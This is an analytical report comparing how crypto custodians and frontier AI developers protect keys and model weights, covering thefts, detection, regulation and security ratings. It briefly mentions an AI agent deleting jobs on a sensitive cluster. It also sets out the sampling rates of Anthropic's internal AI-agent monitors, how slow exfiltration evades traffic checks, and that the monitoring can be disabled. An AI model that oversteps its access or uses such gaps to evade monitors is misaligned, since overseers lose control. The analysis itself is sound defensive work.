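An AI reviewer can catch mistakes a tired person would miss, but it isn't necessarily an independent check. If the same model writes the code, summarizes it for the engineer and reviews it, one weakness in the model can affect all three steps. Adding more copies of that model as reviewers would then help about as little as adding more signers who all relied on Safe's website. Using a different model for review should reduce this risk, though two models trained on similar material may still miss the same flaw.

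Developers don't need to read every change equally closely. Only a small share of changes, such as those to storage permissions or the list of approved programs, could directly expose weights. A company can require a person to read these in full and check them with separate tools, and rely more on automated review for the rest. This works only if the company can identify the dangerous changes, including ones that seem unrelated but affect the same systems.

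AI developers also have an advantage over Bybit, because a bad approval may not cause an immediate loss. Bybit's mistake became irreversible as soon as the Ethereum network accepted the transaction. If a thief gets harmful code onto an AI developer's servers, a strict egress limit can give the company time to notice and undo the change. But a change that raises the egress limit or adds a destination for bulk deliveries can eliminate that time, so approving such a change without reading it is the closest equivalent to what Bybit's executives did.

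## Noticing a theft and limiting the loss

Bybit learned of its mistake within about half an hour because the coins were gone. An AI developer might not find out that its weights had been copied until much later, if ever, and by then it could do far less to limit the loss than a robbed exchange can.

### How a custodian finds out

An exchange records every withdrawal it approves and can continuously compare that record with the blockchain. A transfer that matches no approved withdrawal can set off an alarm within minutes. Outsiders can watch the blockchain too. TRM Labs tagged the addresses involved in the Bybit theft the day it happened, according to its report *TRM Links North Korea to Record $1.5 Billion Record Hack* (2025). The blockchain showed where the coins went but not how the thieves got them, and TRM Labs could only list possibilities, including an insider and a stolen key.

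This alarm comes at the end of an intrusion. *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026) summarizes Binance's own account of the October 2026 theft. In September, an engineer downloaded malicious code during a fake job interview, and Binance's security software missed it. From October 20 the intruders spread to two more devices, and by October 29 they had reached the wallet tools. Binance began investigating after the first transfers, worth almost $400 million.

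A custodian can also fail to notice a stolen key, because copying a key leaves the original in place, as copying weights does. But the thief has to use the key to profit from it, and that transaction appears on the ledger. A custodian that only suspects a copy can move the coins to an address with a new key, so that the old key no longer controls them. A developer has no equivalent, since the stolen weights keep working even if it trains a new model.

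### How a developer might find out

A developer looking for a theft would first check the record of who read the weight files. Servers load models legitimately all day, so the developer needs to notice a load that served no purpose or went to an unfamiliar machine.

Outgoing traffic is another clue, but the total volume may reveal little. If a service normally sends out 1 gigabit per second and this varies by 5% from hour to hour, a thief sending weights at 1 megabit per second adds 0.1%, too little to stand out from the variation. The developer would have to check where the data is going, or whether each outgoing message answers a customer's request. A thief could send out a one-terabyte model in four weeks at about 3.3 megabits per second, and the intruders at Binance went unnoticed for at least that long.

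Finally, a developer may discover a theft when someone uses the stolen copy. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" online, and people noticed that its answers resembled those of a Mistral model. Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked it. To help identify copies, a developer can train its model to give an unusual answer to a secret prompt, then try that prompt on any suspicious service. This works only if the thief lets outsiders use the copy. If a government ran it privately on its own servers, the developer would have nothing to test and might have to rely on a warning from a friendly intelligence agency.

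### What Anthropic monitors

According to rud.is, one of Anthropic's ten main controls on weights is central monitoring that automatically detects unusual activity. The public version of the August 2026 risk report may omit caveats about this control.

More is public about how Anthropic monitors its employees' use of AI. This is separate from monitoring the systems that store weights, but it matters here because an AI agent with an employee's permissions could become a route to them. Anthropic uses AI models to read a sample of this activity:

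| Internal AI activity | Share the monitors read |
|---|---|
| Outputs with extended reasoning from common agent programs | All |
| Consequential actions by common coding agents | 25% |
| Outputs with extended reasoning that involve tools | 5% |
| Other requests that involve tools | 0.2% |
| Everything else | 0.02%, inconsistently |

Sampling works well against misuse that takes many steps in a closely watched category. If an agent needs ten consequential actions and the monitor checks each with 25% probability, it has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of checking at least one. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, that chance falls to about 2%. The monitor must then flag the action as suspicious. A second stage filters out false alarms and passes about 50 cases a week to researchers.

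Anthropic admits that the monitoring misses some agent use and can be disabled in simple ways, which the company doesn't describe publicly. A staff member of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the system in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. Anthropic noticed the agent that deleted jobs on a sensitive cluster only because of the deletion, whereas copying files would have left nothing missing.

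In a spring 2026 risk report, Anthropic classes this kind of monitoring as asynchronous, meaning it happens after the event. It can help investigators reconstruct a theft but may be too late to interrupt a fast one. It also depends on having records. For eleven months, a setting that turned off Anthropic's biology filters for feedback contractors also turned off the log of what those filters would have flagged. The company could still search the transcripts it had kept, and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Someone stealing model weights might leave fewer records to search, as the intruders at Binance did by erasing traces of their first break-in.

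### Stopping a theft in progress

An alarm is of limited use if staff can't shut the thief out quickly. After Binance began investigating, another $1.4 billion in bitcoin left its wallets. The thieves made about 50 more transactions using other mechanisms. Binance said it lost time because its staff had to work out during the attack how to revoke access and authorizations. Most of the theft took only about 20 minutes (Martin, 2026, *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*).

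A developer would likewise need a rehearsed way to revoke logins and cut off servers. Deciding to do so might be harder because the evidence of theft would be weaker. An exchange that sees $400 million leave without authorization knows it is being robbed, whereas a developer might have to interrupt service to its customers because of an unexplained flow of data.

However, interrupting a theft halfway would help a developer more than a custodian. A thief who gets half of the coins gets half of their value, but half of a model's layers don't make a working model. Those layers might still reveal something about the design or save the thief some training.

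### Freezing and recovering coins

Once coins have left, the custodian depends on other companies. Tether, which issues the largest dollar stablecoin, froze about $971 million of the tokens stolen from Binance 37 minutes after the main transfers, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). Circle, another issuer, froze $823 million three minutes later. Both companies acted before the thieves had exchanged these tokens for other assets. By November 23, US authorities had helped to freeze, seize or return more than $2.9 billion, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Action to Recover More Than $1 Billion* (2026). The department also began forfeiture proceedings over $1.1 billion to help recover Binance's assets.

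Bybit got back much less because the thieves took mostly ether, which has no issuer. It offered a 10% bounty on any funds people helped recover. The Block's *Bybit offers 10% bounty to anyone who assists in recovering funds* reports that the team behind cmETH, a token tied to ether, soon recovered $43.5 million worth, and that Tether accounted for another $181,000. In August 2026 Bybit (2026) put its total recoveries at about $48.4 million, so nearly all of the recovered money came back at the start. Exchanges and custodians had frozen another $30.5 million.

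| | Bybit, February 2025 | Binance, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen | About $1.5 billion | About $6.3 billion |
| Frozen, seized or recovered | About $79 million by August 2026 | Over $2.9 billion by November 23, 2026 |
| Share of the loss | 5% | 46% |

Speed matters because the thieves, according to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, make thousands of transactions to overwhelm investigators. The paper identifies three stages of laundering at which others can freeze the funds, including the exchange into bitcoin. After that, courts can help with coins that investigators have located. Bybit has sued North Korea in a US court and obtained an injunction that forbids the holders of identified assets to move them, which exchanges will probably obey but North Korean hackers won't.

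### Paying for what is gone

An exchange also has to keep paying customers who want to leave. Bybit let customers keep withdrawing, and Zhou said the company received more than 350,000 withdrawal requests in the first ten hours. It borrowed ether from other firms, including 40,000 from its rival Bitget, and bought more. Three days after the theft, Zhou announced that Bybit again held enough to match its customers' balances.

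Binance suspended withdrawals but promised to cover all losses. Two days after the theft, it had covered 90% of the stolen assets and expected to reopen withdrawals the next day, according to The National's *Binance covers 90 per cent of assets stolen in $6.3 billion hack* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack* (2026) reports that customers withdrew a net $4.72 billion. The exchange therefore needed enough available funds to pay these customers as well as cover the loss.

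Insurance covers only part of such a theft. The custodian BitGo has advertised a policy of $250 million, about a sixth of what Bybit lost. A policy that pays for stolen keys also may not pay when authorized staff sign a fraudulent transfer, as they did at Bybit.

An exchange can use an insurance payout to replace its customers' stolen coins. For a developer, insurance could pay for the investigation and perhaps for lost business, but it couldn't undo the theft. Insurers would also find it harder to price coverage for weights, because they have a long record of coin thefts but hardly any known thefts of frontier weights.

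### What a developer can still do

After a copy of the weights has been stolen, a developer can close the route the thief used, replace stolen credentials and tell the government, as the law may require. Governments can look for the copy and perhaps seize any machines within reach that are running it. The developer can also warn cloud companies, since the thief needs accelerators to run the model and may rent them. This is like asking exchanges to freeze stolen coins, but it is less likely to work because a copy of the weights has no public trail. Confidential computing would also help the thief hide the model from the cloud company.

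The developer can reduce the harm in other ways. If the model is good at finding software flaws, the developer can use its own copy to find them first and help suppliers fix them. It can also release a better model, which makes the stolen one less commercially valuable. Neither step makes the stolen copy less capable.

### Whether visible losses improve security

A custodian seems to have a stronger reason than an AI developer to invest in security. When a custodian is robbed, the loss is immediate, customers see it, and the company may have to pay for it. Other custodians can also learn from the theft and compare the cost of a control with the cost of going without it. A developer that doesn't notice its weights have leaked can't learn from the theft and may keep relying on the control that failed.

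Large thefts have continued since the Bybit hack. Two attacks, on the crypto platforms Drift and KelpDAO, accounted for 76% of the value stolen in crypto hacks from January to April 2026, according to TRM Labs' *North Korea Stole 76% of All Crypto Hack Value in 2026* (2026). Thefts from Bitget and Binance followed in the autumn.

These thefts don't prove that custodians failed to invest in security, because the money that motivates them to defend themselves also attracts thieves. Binance says it stopped 57 North Korean attempts in 2026 besides the one that succeeded. If a firm has a 98% chance of stopping each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of stopping all 58 is 0.98⁵⁸, or about 31%. A well-defended firm can therefore still be robbed if it is attacked often enough.

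Binance's slow response is better evidence against the incentive argument. Twenty months after the Bybit hack, the world's largest exchange still had to improvise a way to revoke access during a theft. A prepared procedure would have cost very little compared with $6.3 billion.

Developers have commercial reasons to protect their weights too, since the weights are their main product. A developer could lose many customers to a competitor that stole its model and sold it cheaply, but would lose none to a government that used it for hacking. In either case, the developer would keep its own copy and might replace the model within months.

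A theft can cost the public more than it costs the developer. Suppose a control costs $20 million a year and cuts the annual chance of theft from 4% to 2%. If a theft would cost the developer $500 million, the control saves the developer an average of $10 million a year and isn't worth buying. If the theft would also cause $2 billion of harm to other people, the total saving averages $50 million a year and the control is worth buying.

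A theft from a custodian also harms people outside the company. Greig notes that, according to investigators from the United Nations and several governments, much of the stolen cryptocurrency pays for North Korean missiles. Still, the harm to the exchange itself is large, certain and quick, so self-interest justifies more of the security spending the public would want than it does at an AI developer. Even with this stronger incentive, custodians have not reliably achieved good security, so there is even less reason to assume that developers have.

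### What a lack of reported thefts shows

A theft of weights becomes public only if someone notices it and then discloses it. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, commentator thezvi (2026) credits Anthropic with revealing alarming problems that it did not have to disclose. He considers the August report moderately good news, provided that the company isn't omitting the worst problems.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this matters. Suppose that before hearing any news, an outsider sees a 10% chance that thieves robbed a particular firm last year. If the firm is a large exchange, a major theft would become public with a probability of perhaps 99%. After a year without reports, the chance that a theft took place falls to

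0.10 × 0.01 / (0.10 × 0.01 + 0.90) ≈ 0.1%.

For an AI developer, suppose there is a 50% chance that somebody notices the theft and a 60% chance that it then becomes public. Only 30% of thefts would come to light, and the result is

0.10 × 0.70 / (0.10 × 0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 7%.

A year with no reported theft almost rules out a major theft at the exchange but barely changes the estimated chance of one at the developer. It doesn't show that either firm could withstand a serious attempt, because perhaps nobody made one. A developer could provide better evidence by letting outside testers try to smuggle out a dummy file the size of its model weights, then publishing how far they got and how long its staff took to notice.

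## Regulation, audits and certification

A custodian licensed in New York must open its records and premises to state examiners. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, does not provide for such inspections. AI developers publish more about their security than custodians do, but they largely choose which standard to meet and who checks their compliance.

### New York's custody guidance

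A firm that stores cryptocurrency for people in New York needs either a BitLicense or a limited purpose trust charter. The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) grants both and supervises the firms that hold them.

The department's guidance on custody is mainly about bankruptcy. The first version, NYDFS's *Guidance on Custodial Structures for Customer Protection in the Event of Insolvency* (2023), came out two months after the exchange FTX collapsed with billions of dollars of customers' money missing. A new version replaced it on September 30, 2025, with immediate effect, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Arnold & Porter's *SEC and New York DFS Release New Cryptocurrency Guidance on Custody* (2025) describes four main requirements:

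- The custodian keeps customers' coins separate from its own. It may pool several customers' coins in one wallet if its records show what each customer owns.
- It holds the coins only for safekeeping, so it can't use them as collateral for a loan.
- It needs the department's approval before it starts using a sub-custodian, another firm that stores the coins on its behalf. The sub-custodian should have a New York license or charter, or be under a regulator that NYDFS considers substantially similar.
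- It discloses its terms in writing, and customers acknowledge receiving them before their first transaction.

Suppose a custodian fails while holding 1,000 bitcoin for its customers, owes other creditors the same value, and has no other assets. If the coins still belong to the customers, the customers get all 1,000 back. If a court treats the coins as the custodian's property, the customers share them with the other creditors and get about 500. But if hackers have already taken 400 bitcoin, the guidance only helps establish who owns the remaining 600.

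### New York's cybersecurity rules

Protection against hackers comes mainly from a separate regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, which also covers banks and insurers. The current version is NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023). Its main duties are:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Assess the firm's cybersecurity risks | Every year, and after any change that materially affects them |
| Penetration test: try to break in from inside and outside the firm's systems | Every year |
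| Review employees' access and remove what they no longer need | Every year |
| Rehearse the response to an attack and test the backups | Every year |
| Require multifactor authentication for everyone who uses any of the firm's systems | In force since November 1, 2025 |
| Report a serious incident to NYDFS | Within 72 hours of determining that it happened |
| Report a payment to extortionists | Within 24 hours, with an explanation within 30 days |
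| Certify compliance for the previous year, or admit where the firm fell short | April 15 |

The chief executive and the head of information security both sign the April statement, and the firm keeps the supporting evidence for five years. NYDFS phased in the new duties over two years. Orrick's *NYDFS’ amendments go into effect on November 1* (2025) covers the last ones, on multifactor authentication and keeping an inventory of systems.

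The regulation has extra requirements for large firms, roughly those with more than 2,000 employees or $1 billion in annual revenue. They must monitor privileged accounts, collect security logs in one place and arrange independent audits. A firm's own auditors qualify as independent if its managers and owners can't influence their decisions. Its own staff may also carry out the penetration test.

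The BitLicense regulation's cybersecurity section (New York Codes, Rules and Regulations, *Section 200.16*) adds a quarterly vulnerability assessment and an annual report to the department. It doesn't mention private keys or cold wallets, so New York, unlike Japan and Hong Kong, sets no general minimum for cold storage. The department can still ask more of a particular firm, because it signs supervisory agreements with licensees and examines them itself.

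### What the examiners found

NYDFS examines each BitLicense holder at least once every two calendar years. *Section 200.13* of the New York Codes, Rules and Regulations requires the firm to give examiners access to all its books and records and, in a special investigation, to all relevant facilities.

The New York Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) fined the exchange bitFlyer USA $1.2 million in May 2023 as a result of examinations in 2018 and 2020. The company had relied on an IT audit by a related firm instead of assessing its own risks, according to Orrick's *Top 5 Takeaways from NYDFS $1.2 Million Fine in Cybersecurity Case* (2023). Blockworks' *BitFlyer Fined $1.2M by NYDFS for Failing to Meet Cybersecurity Requirements* reports that many of the company's written policies were translations from Japanese, with some passages badly translated and the graphs not translated at all.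 Faegre Drinker's *New York Department of Financial Services Levies $1.2 Million Fine* (2023) interprets the case as a sign that the department no longer waits for a cyberattack before acting.

The New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) fined Coinbase $50 million in January 2023, and Coinbase committed to spend another $50 million on compliance. Most of the violations in *In the Matter of Coinbase, Inc.* (2023) concern money laundering controls. The only cybersecurity violation was the late reporting of a 2021 phishing campaign in which criminals got into about 6,000 customers' accounts. Coinbase told the US Secret Service about it in May but didn't tell NYDFS until September.

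Another episode in the order reveals more about security. In spring 2021, a man posing as a company's representative opened a Coinbase account in its name and asked for a daily withdrawal limit 50 times higher. Coinbase agreed, although the account had never been used. In a single day, he then moved more than $150 million from the company's bank account to Coinbase, bought cryptocurrency and sent it elsewhere. Coinbase learned of this six days later from the company's bank, and the authorities eventually recovered the money. The order treats the case as a failure to check customers, but the case also shows that a withdrawal limit offers little protection if staff raise it on request.

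Enforcement is slow. In August 2026, NYDFS fined a money transmitter $250,000 after an investigation that began with a ransomware attack in September 2022, according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with money transmitter for $250K over alleged cybersecurity regulation violations* (2026). The company's risk assessment did not cover the threats specific to its business or whether its existing controls were adequate, as Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026) explains. The department found a similar weakness at the crypto firm Genesis, which it fined $8 million for this and other violations, according to Hunton's *NYDFS issues $8 million fine against virtual currency company*.

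### What audit reports and certificates test

Custodians' clients rely on private auditors as well as regulators. In September 2025, staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission agreed not to object if investment funds keep cryptocurrency with state trust companies. Arnold & Porter notes that a fund must first review the trust company's audited accounts and satisfactory reports on its internal controls.

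Those reports are usually SOC reports, which follow standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. Custodians often also obtain certificates under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and the CryptoCurrency Security Standard (CCSS), which an industry body wrote specifically for wallets.

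| | What it tests | Period covered | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 1 Type II | Controls that affect clients' financial statements, such as matching balances to the blockchain | Usually 6 to 12 months | Security that has no bearing on those statements |
| SOC 2 Type II | Whether the company's controls met general criteria for security and, if it chooses, for subjects such as confidentiality | Usually 3 to 12 months | Systems outside the company's description, and whether a skilled thief could get past the controls |
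| ISO 27001 | Whether the company identifies its risks and manages them systematically | Three years, with yearly checks | Parts of the company outside the certificate's scope, and how strong each control is |
| CCSS | How the company creates, stores, uses and replaces private keys | One year | Most systems unrelated to the wallets |

In a SOC 2 audit, the company describes its own system and chooses the controls that are supposed to meet the criteria. ISO 27001 comes with a list of 93 controls, but a company can leave some out if it explains why. Two firms with the same certificate may therefore have very different security. To see how they differ, a client has to read the full SOC report, which companies usually share only under a confidentiality agreement.

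Auditors also rely on samples. Suppose 1% of a custodian's withdrawals skipped the second approval, and an auditor checks 25 withdrawals at random. The chance of finding no exceptions is 0.99²⁵, or about 78%. A sample like this can show that staff usually follow a procedure, but it can miss rare exceptions, and one can be enough for a theft.

The CCSS comes closest to addressing the problem at Bybit, because it calls for firms to verify the destination and amount of a payment before using a key. Bybit's chief executive checked the destination, but on a falsified website. An auditor who confirmed that the check took place would also have needed to ask whether the signers had a second source for the payment details they were reading.

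OpenAI and Anthropic have some of the same security credentials as crypto custodians, including SOC 2 Type II reports and ISO 27001 certificates. Business customers want these mainly as assurance about their own data. A SOC 2 report can thoroughly assess how a developer protects customers' conversations without testing whether an employee could copy the model.

### Which rules applied to Bybit

Bybit did not have a BitLicense and did not accept US customers, so New York's rules did not cover it. The crypto regulator in Dubai, where Bybit is based, had given it only provisional approval in September 2024, which did not yet allow it to operate under a license. The exchange had licenses in a few other countries, such as Kazakhstan, but these covered local businesses. Hong Kong had put Bybit on a public list of suspicious platforms, and Japan had warned it for serving customers there without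 registering. No regulator with detailed rules on key storage appears to have supervised the wallet that the thieves emptied.

Stricter supervision might not have prevented the theft. A rule requiring a minimum share of assets in cold storage would not have helped, because the thieves stole from a cold wallet. Part 500 would probably have required Bybit to assess Safe, its wallet supplier, by asking about controls such as multifactor authentication and encryption. Safe could truthfully have answered that it used multifactor authentication, which didn't stop the thieves. A good examiner might have asked how the signers verified their transactions, but Part 500 doesn't require that question.

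### Laws on the security of model weights

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its strictest duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) requires the framework to describe the developer's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" from both outsiders and employees. The law doesn't define "unreleased", but the term presumably includes the weights of a model like Claude or ChatGPT, which customers can use but can't download.

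SB 53 sets no minimum standard for those practices. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) objects to this and argues that government agencies should be able to set binding ones. The group contrasted SB 53 with the RAISE Act passed by New York's legislature, which required reasonable cybersecurity protections. But in March 2026, New York amended the RAISE Act to follow California's approach. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, the two laws now have nearly the same wording on unreleased weights.

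The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and puts NYDFS, the department that examines crypto firms, in charge of overseeing AI developers. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes a new office that will monitor compliance and can write detailed rules. Large developers will pay the office's running costs and must file a statement of ownership before they operate a frontier model in the state. This registration does not involve approving their security. The law firm warns that the federal government may challenge both state laws.

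The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to ensure "an adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 explains how a company can show that it complies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused. A signatory must name the attackers it intends to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state, and adopt suitable protections. These include secure storage, limits on access and independent security reviews, though a company may use alternatives that achieve the same goal. A March 2025 draft set RAND's SL3 or an equivalent as the minimum, but the final version names no level.

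The three sets of rules differ most when someone steals weights and nobody gets hurt. Suppose a developer discovers that a foreign government has copied its best model. Under SB 53, the theft is reportable only if it "results in death or bodily injury", so the developer doesn't have to tell California. The RAISE Act uses the same definition, so its 72-hour deadline, much shorter than California's 15 days, doesn't apply either. Under the European code, the developer would have to report the theft within five days, even if nobody was hurt.

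A New York custodian that lost customers' coins to hackers would have to report the theft within 72 hours because it materially harmed the business. The state laws on AI do not require a developer to report a theft of weights before anyone has used the stolen copy to cause harm, which is when a warning would be most useful.

### Company policies and Anthropic's change of approach

Before these laws, weight security depended on developers' voluntary promises, and their policies still contain most of the detail. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework recommends RAND security levels, from SL2 to SL4, for models that reach certain dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires stronger security for more dangerous models, but allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a comparable model without such safeguards.

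Anthropic used to make the firmest promise. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company had to have the matching security standard in place, and it committed to pause if it couldn't meet the standard. In February 2026, it replaced this system with three kinds of document:

- Recommendations say what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, including protections that it doesn't promise to adopt alone.
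- A roadmap sets out the company's own security goals, which are public but not binding.
- Risk reports, due every three to six months, describe the safeguards it has and the risks that remain. In some cases outside reviewers examine them.

Anthropic argued that one company can't reach the highest levels of security without help from governments and may fall behind less careful competitors if it stops alone. Its earlier security promise was also less firm than it looked, since Anthropic had excluded more insiders from the threats it covered shortly before introducing the ASL-3 safeguards. A risk report can describe partial protection and known weaknesses, so it can be more informative than a statement that the company meets its own standard.

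However, a developer can miss a roadmap goal without breaking a promise. SB 53 reinforces this problem because it requires a developer to comply with whatever its framework contains, so a company that writes a specific security level into its framework takes on a legal risk that a competitor with vaguer wording avoids. But the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives an honest risk report more legal weight in 2026 than it would have had a year earlier.

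### Supervision of custodians and developers compared

| | Custodian with a BitLicense | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a fixed standard? | Yes for general cybersecurity, but not for storing keys | No in California and New York; the EU code sets objectives, and the developer chooses how to meet them |
| Who inspects? | NYDFS, at least once every two calendar years | No government body on a regular schedule |
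| What access do inspectors get? | All books and records, and relevant facilities | California receives summaries and incident reports; the European Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model |
| What is published? | Penalties and the findings behind them, but not ordinary examination reports | Frameworks, model reports and, in Anthropic's case, risk reports, with redactions |
| What happens on failure? | Fines, a compulsory outside monitor or loss of the license | Fines: up to $1 million per violation in California; $1 million to $3 million in New York from 2027; up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, in the EU |

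Custodians face much stronger supervision out of public view than AI developers do. The public can read more about how Anthropic protects its weights than about how a typical custodian protects its keys, but NYDFS examiners can ask a custodian for the evidence behind its claims. Readers of a developer's report have to trust the company or the reviewers it selected. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both require developers to keep unredacted versions of their documents for five years, which would help investigators after an incident but does little to prevent one.

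California's fines are also small compared with the cost of security. The developer in the earlier example wouldn't buy a control that costs $20 million a year to avoid a $1 million fine. It might do so to avoid the European maximum of 3% of revenue, which is $300 million for a company with annual revenue of $10 billion. The European Commission has only been able to impose such fines since August 2026, so there is little evidence of how strictly it will interpret an "adequate" level of security.

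The more serious threat to a custodian is losing its license, without which it can't legally do business in the state. A supervisor can also intervene without revoking the license. In the Coinbase case, NYDFS chose an independent monitor, who reported on the company's progress, and made the company submit its spending plans for approval. SB 53 does not provide for anything similar.

### Whether compliance stops a state attacker

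Critics of certification object that it measures whether a firm follows procedures, not whether it could keep out a government's hackers. The Coinbase order contains an example of compliance work that was complete on paper but not reliably done. By late 2021, the company had more than 100,000 unreviewed alerts about suspicious transactions. It brought in over a thousand contractors and told NYDFS in April 2022 that the backlog was gone. An audit firm then sampled the work of three contractors who had cleared about 73,000 alerts, and more than half of the sampled alerts failed the check.

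The recent thefts only partly support the objection. Part 500 requires firms to rehearse their incident response every year, the kind of preparation that Binance lacked in October 2026. It also requires them to remove unnecessary access, such as the leftover permission that thieves used at Ronin. But that permission was only a few months out of date, so a firm that reviewed access once a year could have met the deadline and still been robbed. At Bybit, the weakness was at a supplier and in what the signers could see, areas where standard checklists help least.

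Compliance is reasonable evidence that a firm has dealt with common weaknesses, which state hackers exploit as readily as criminals do, but poor evidence that it could stop an attacker who studies it for months looking for something the checklist omits. An uncertified firm is not necessarily less secure than a certified one, since it may have spent the money on better engineers instead.

An EU law on the digital resilience of financial firms, which has applied since January 2025, requires the most important firms to undergo a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. The testers study the groups most likely to attack the firm, then spend at least twelve weeks imitating their methods against its live systems. Most of the firm's staff don't know about the test. It is far more realistic than an audit, but still a small effort compared with what RAND expects a leading state to put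 into an attack.

Neither New York's rules for custodians nor SB 53 requires a test of this kind. NYDFS could try to introduce one for AI developers with the rulemaking power it gains in January 2027, but it might have difficulty justifying the rule because the RAISE Act only requires developers to describe how they protect their weights and doesn't set a level of protection to test against.

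## How secure AI developers are today

No public authority grades the security of AI developers, so outsiders have to judge it from expert ratings, the companies' own reports and the few known break-ins.

### What RAND recommended in 2024

RAND's 2024 report on model weights, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, gave no named company a security level. It did find that frontier developers as a group had not fully adopted a number of important protections, most of which they could put in place within about a year if they made it a priority. RAND urged them to:

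- write a security plan aimed specifically at the theft of weights
- keep all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems
- reduce the number of people who can reach the weights
- harden the software through which people use a model, so that nobody can extract the weights through it
- run an insider-threat program
- build several layers of defense in case one fails
- hire outside testers who can realistically imitate the likely attackers
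- adopt confidential computing, which RAND considered harder than the rest

RAND also wanted developers to start three longer projects that SL5 would need. Developers would physically limit bandwidth, completely isolate the networks used for training and research, and build a device that holds a model's weights and answers requests without releasing them, much as a hardware security module does with a private key.

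### Outside ratings

In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, though the most advanced might have started on parts of SL4 and some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit that works with developers' security staff, but offered this as a personal estimate because the companies don't publish their levels. Thiergart also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware, including laptops, which RAND rules out from SL2 upward.

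Eighteen months later, on December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Its sources were two people familiar with the matter, according to Faisal, and Reuters could not independently verify the story. Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper they were "not even fully" at SL3 and that stopping China would take much more. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do a lot more and that the government should require it.

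Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to the company's internal systems, which is a good reason to doubt the exact grade. Many SL3 controls are invisible from outside, such as limits on who can read the weights and responses to attempts to copy them. An assessor could grade a company too low by missing a control it keeps secret, or too high by missing a forgotten copy of the weights. The phrase "just below SL3" is also vague. Because the levels are cumulative, a company would fall below SL3 whether it lacked one minor control or a working insider-threat program.

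The objection doesn't affect the main conclusion, because Anthropic had already conceded that conclusion. Faisal notes that the company said in its August risk report that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, which it released in May 2025.

The companies may have improved their security over the eighteen months even though the two ratings are similar. RAND defines each level by the attacker it should stop, so a company can add controls all year and stay at the same level if attackers improve as fast.

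Both ratings concern weights, but these companies also need to protect discoveries that take up much less data. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, US officials had recently revealed that OpenAI and Anthropic had developed software that can break certain encryption standards. Such a discovery might fit in a few pages of text or code. Egress limits that would delay the theft of terabytes of weights for months wouldn't delay its theft at all, so a developer's discoveries could be easier to steal than its weights, even if it protects the weights at SL3.

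### Anthropic's account of its own security

Anthropic describes its protection of weights in more detail than its competitors do. Its latest risk report came out on August 14, 2026 and covers the period to July 15, according to The Next Web. It lists ten controls, which fall into six groups by purpose:

| Purpose | Controls |
|---|---|
| Make a stolen login less useful | Hardware security keys; approved devices only; hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts; rejection of privileged operations from unapproved network locations |
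| Prevent one person from acting alone | Two-party approval for access to weights |
| Block malicious programs | A list of programs that may run |
| Contain an intruder | Network segmentation |
| Keep weights from leaving | Egress limits; restrictions on cloud storage locations |
| Notice an attack | Central monitoring that detects unusual activity |

Four of the ten controls on Anthropic's public list deal with stolen logins, a sensible emphasis because thieves use them so often. Two-party approval makes it harder to steal weights by bribing one employee, but none of the ten directly addresses someone who opens a server or tampers with a chip before delivery. Anthropic presents these as its notable controls, so it may well have others, but the list is stronger evidence of protection against remote hackers than against spies.

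Readers also can't tell how complete these controls are, because the public version leaves out caveats about six of the ten. If those six were chosen at random, there would be about an 87% chance (1 − 4/10 × 3/9) that at least one of the two controls on weights leaving had a caveat. Some caveats may be trivial, such as an exception for one old system that holds no weights. Others could describe a way around the control, which would be a good reason to keep them secret.

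According to rud.is, the report limits the ASL-3 protections to defending against cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It excludes sophisticated insiders and state attackers who use novel chains of zero-days, which are software flaws that the supplier doesn't know about and so hasn't fixed. A chain combines several flaws, for example one to get into a laptop, another to take full control of it and a third to reach a server.

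Whether Anthropic's safety policy excludes state attackers depends on their methods. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 paper that scores companies' safety policies, quotes the version then in force. That version covered state programs that used "broad-based and non-targeted techniques" and equated these with attacks that involve no novel chain. The wording does not make clear whether the policy also covered attacks that were targeted but not novel, such as a state singling out Anthropic with a fake job interview.

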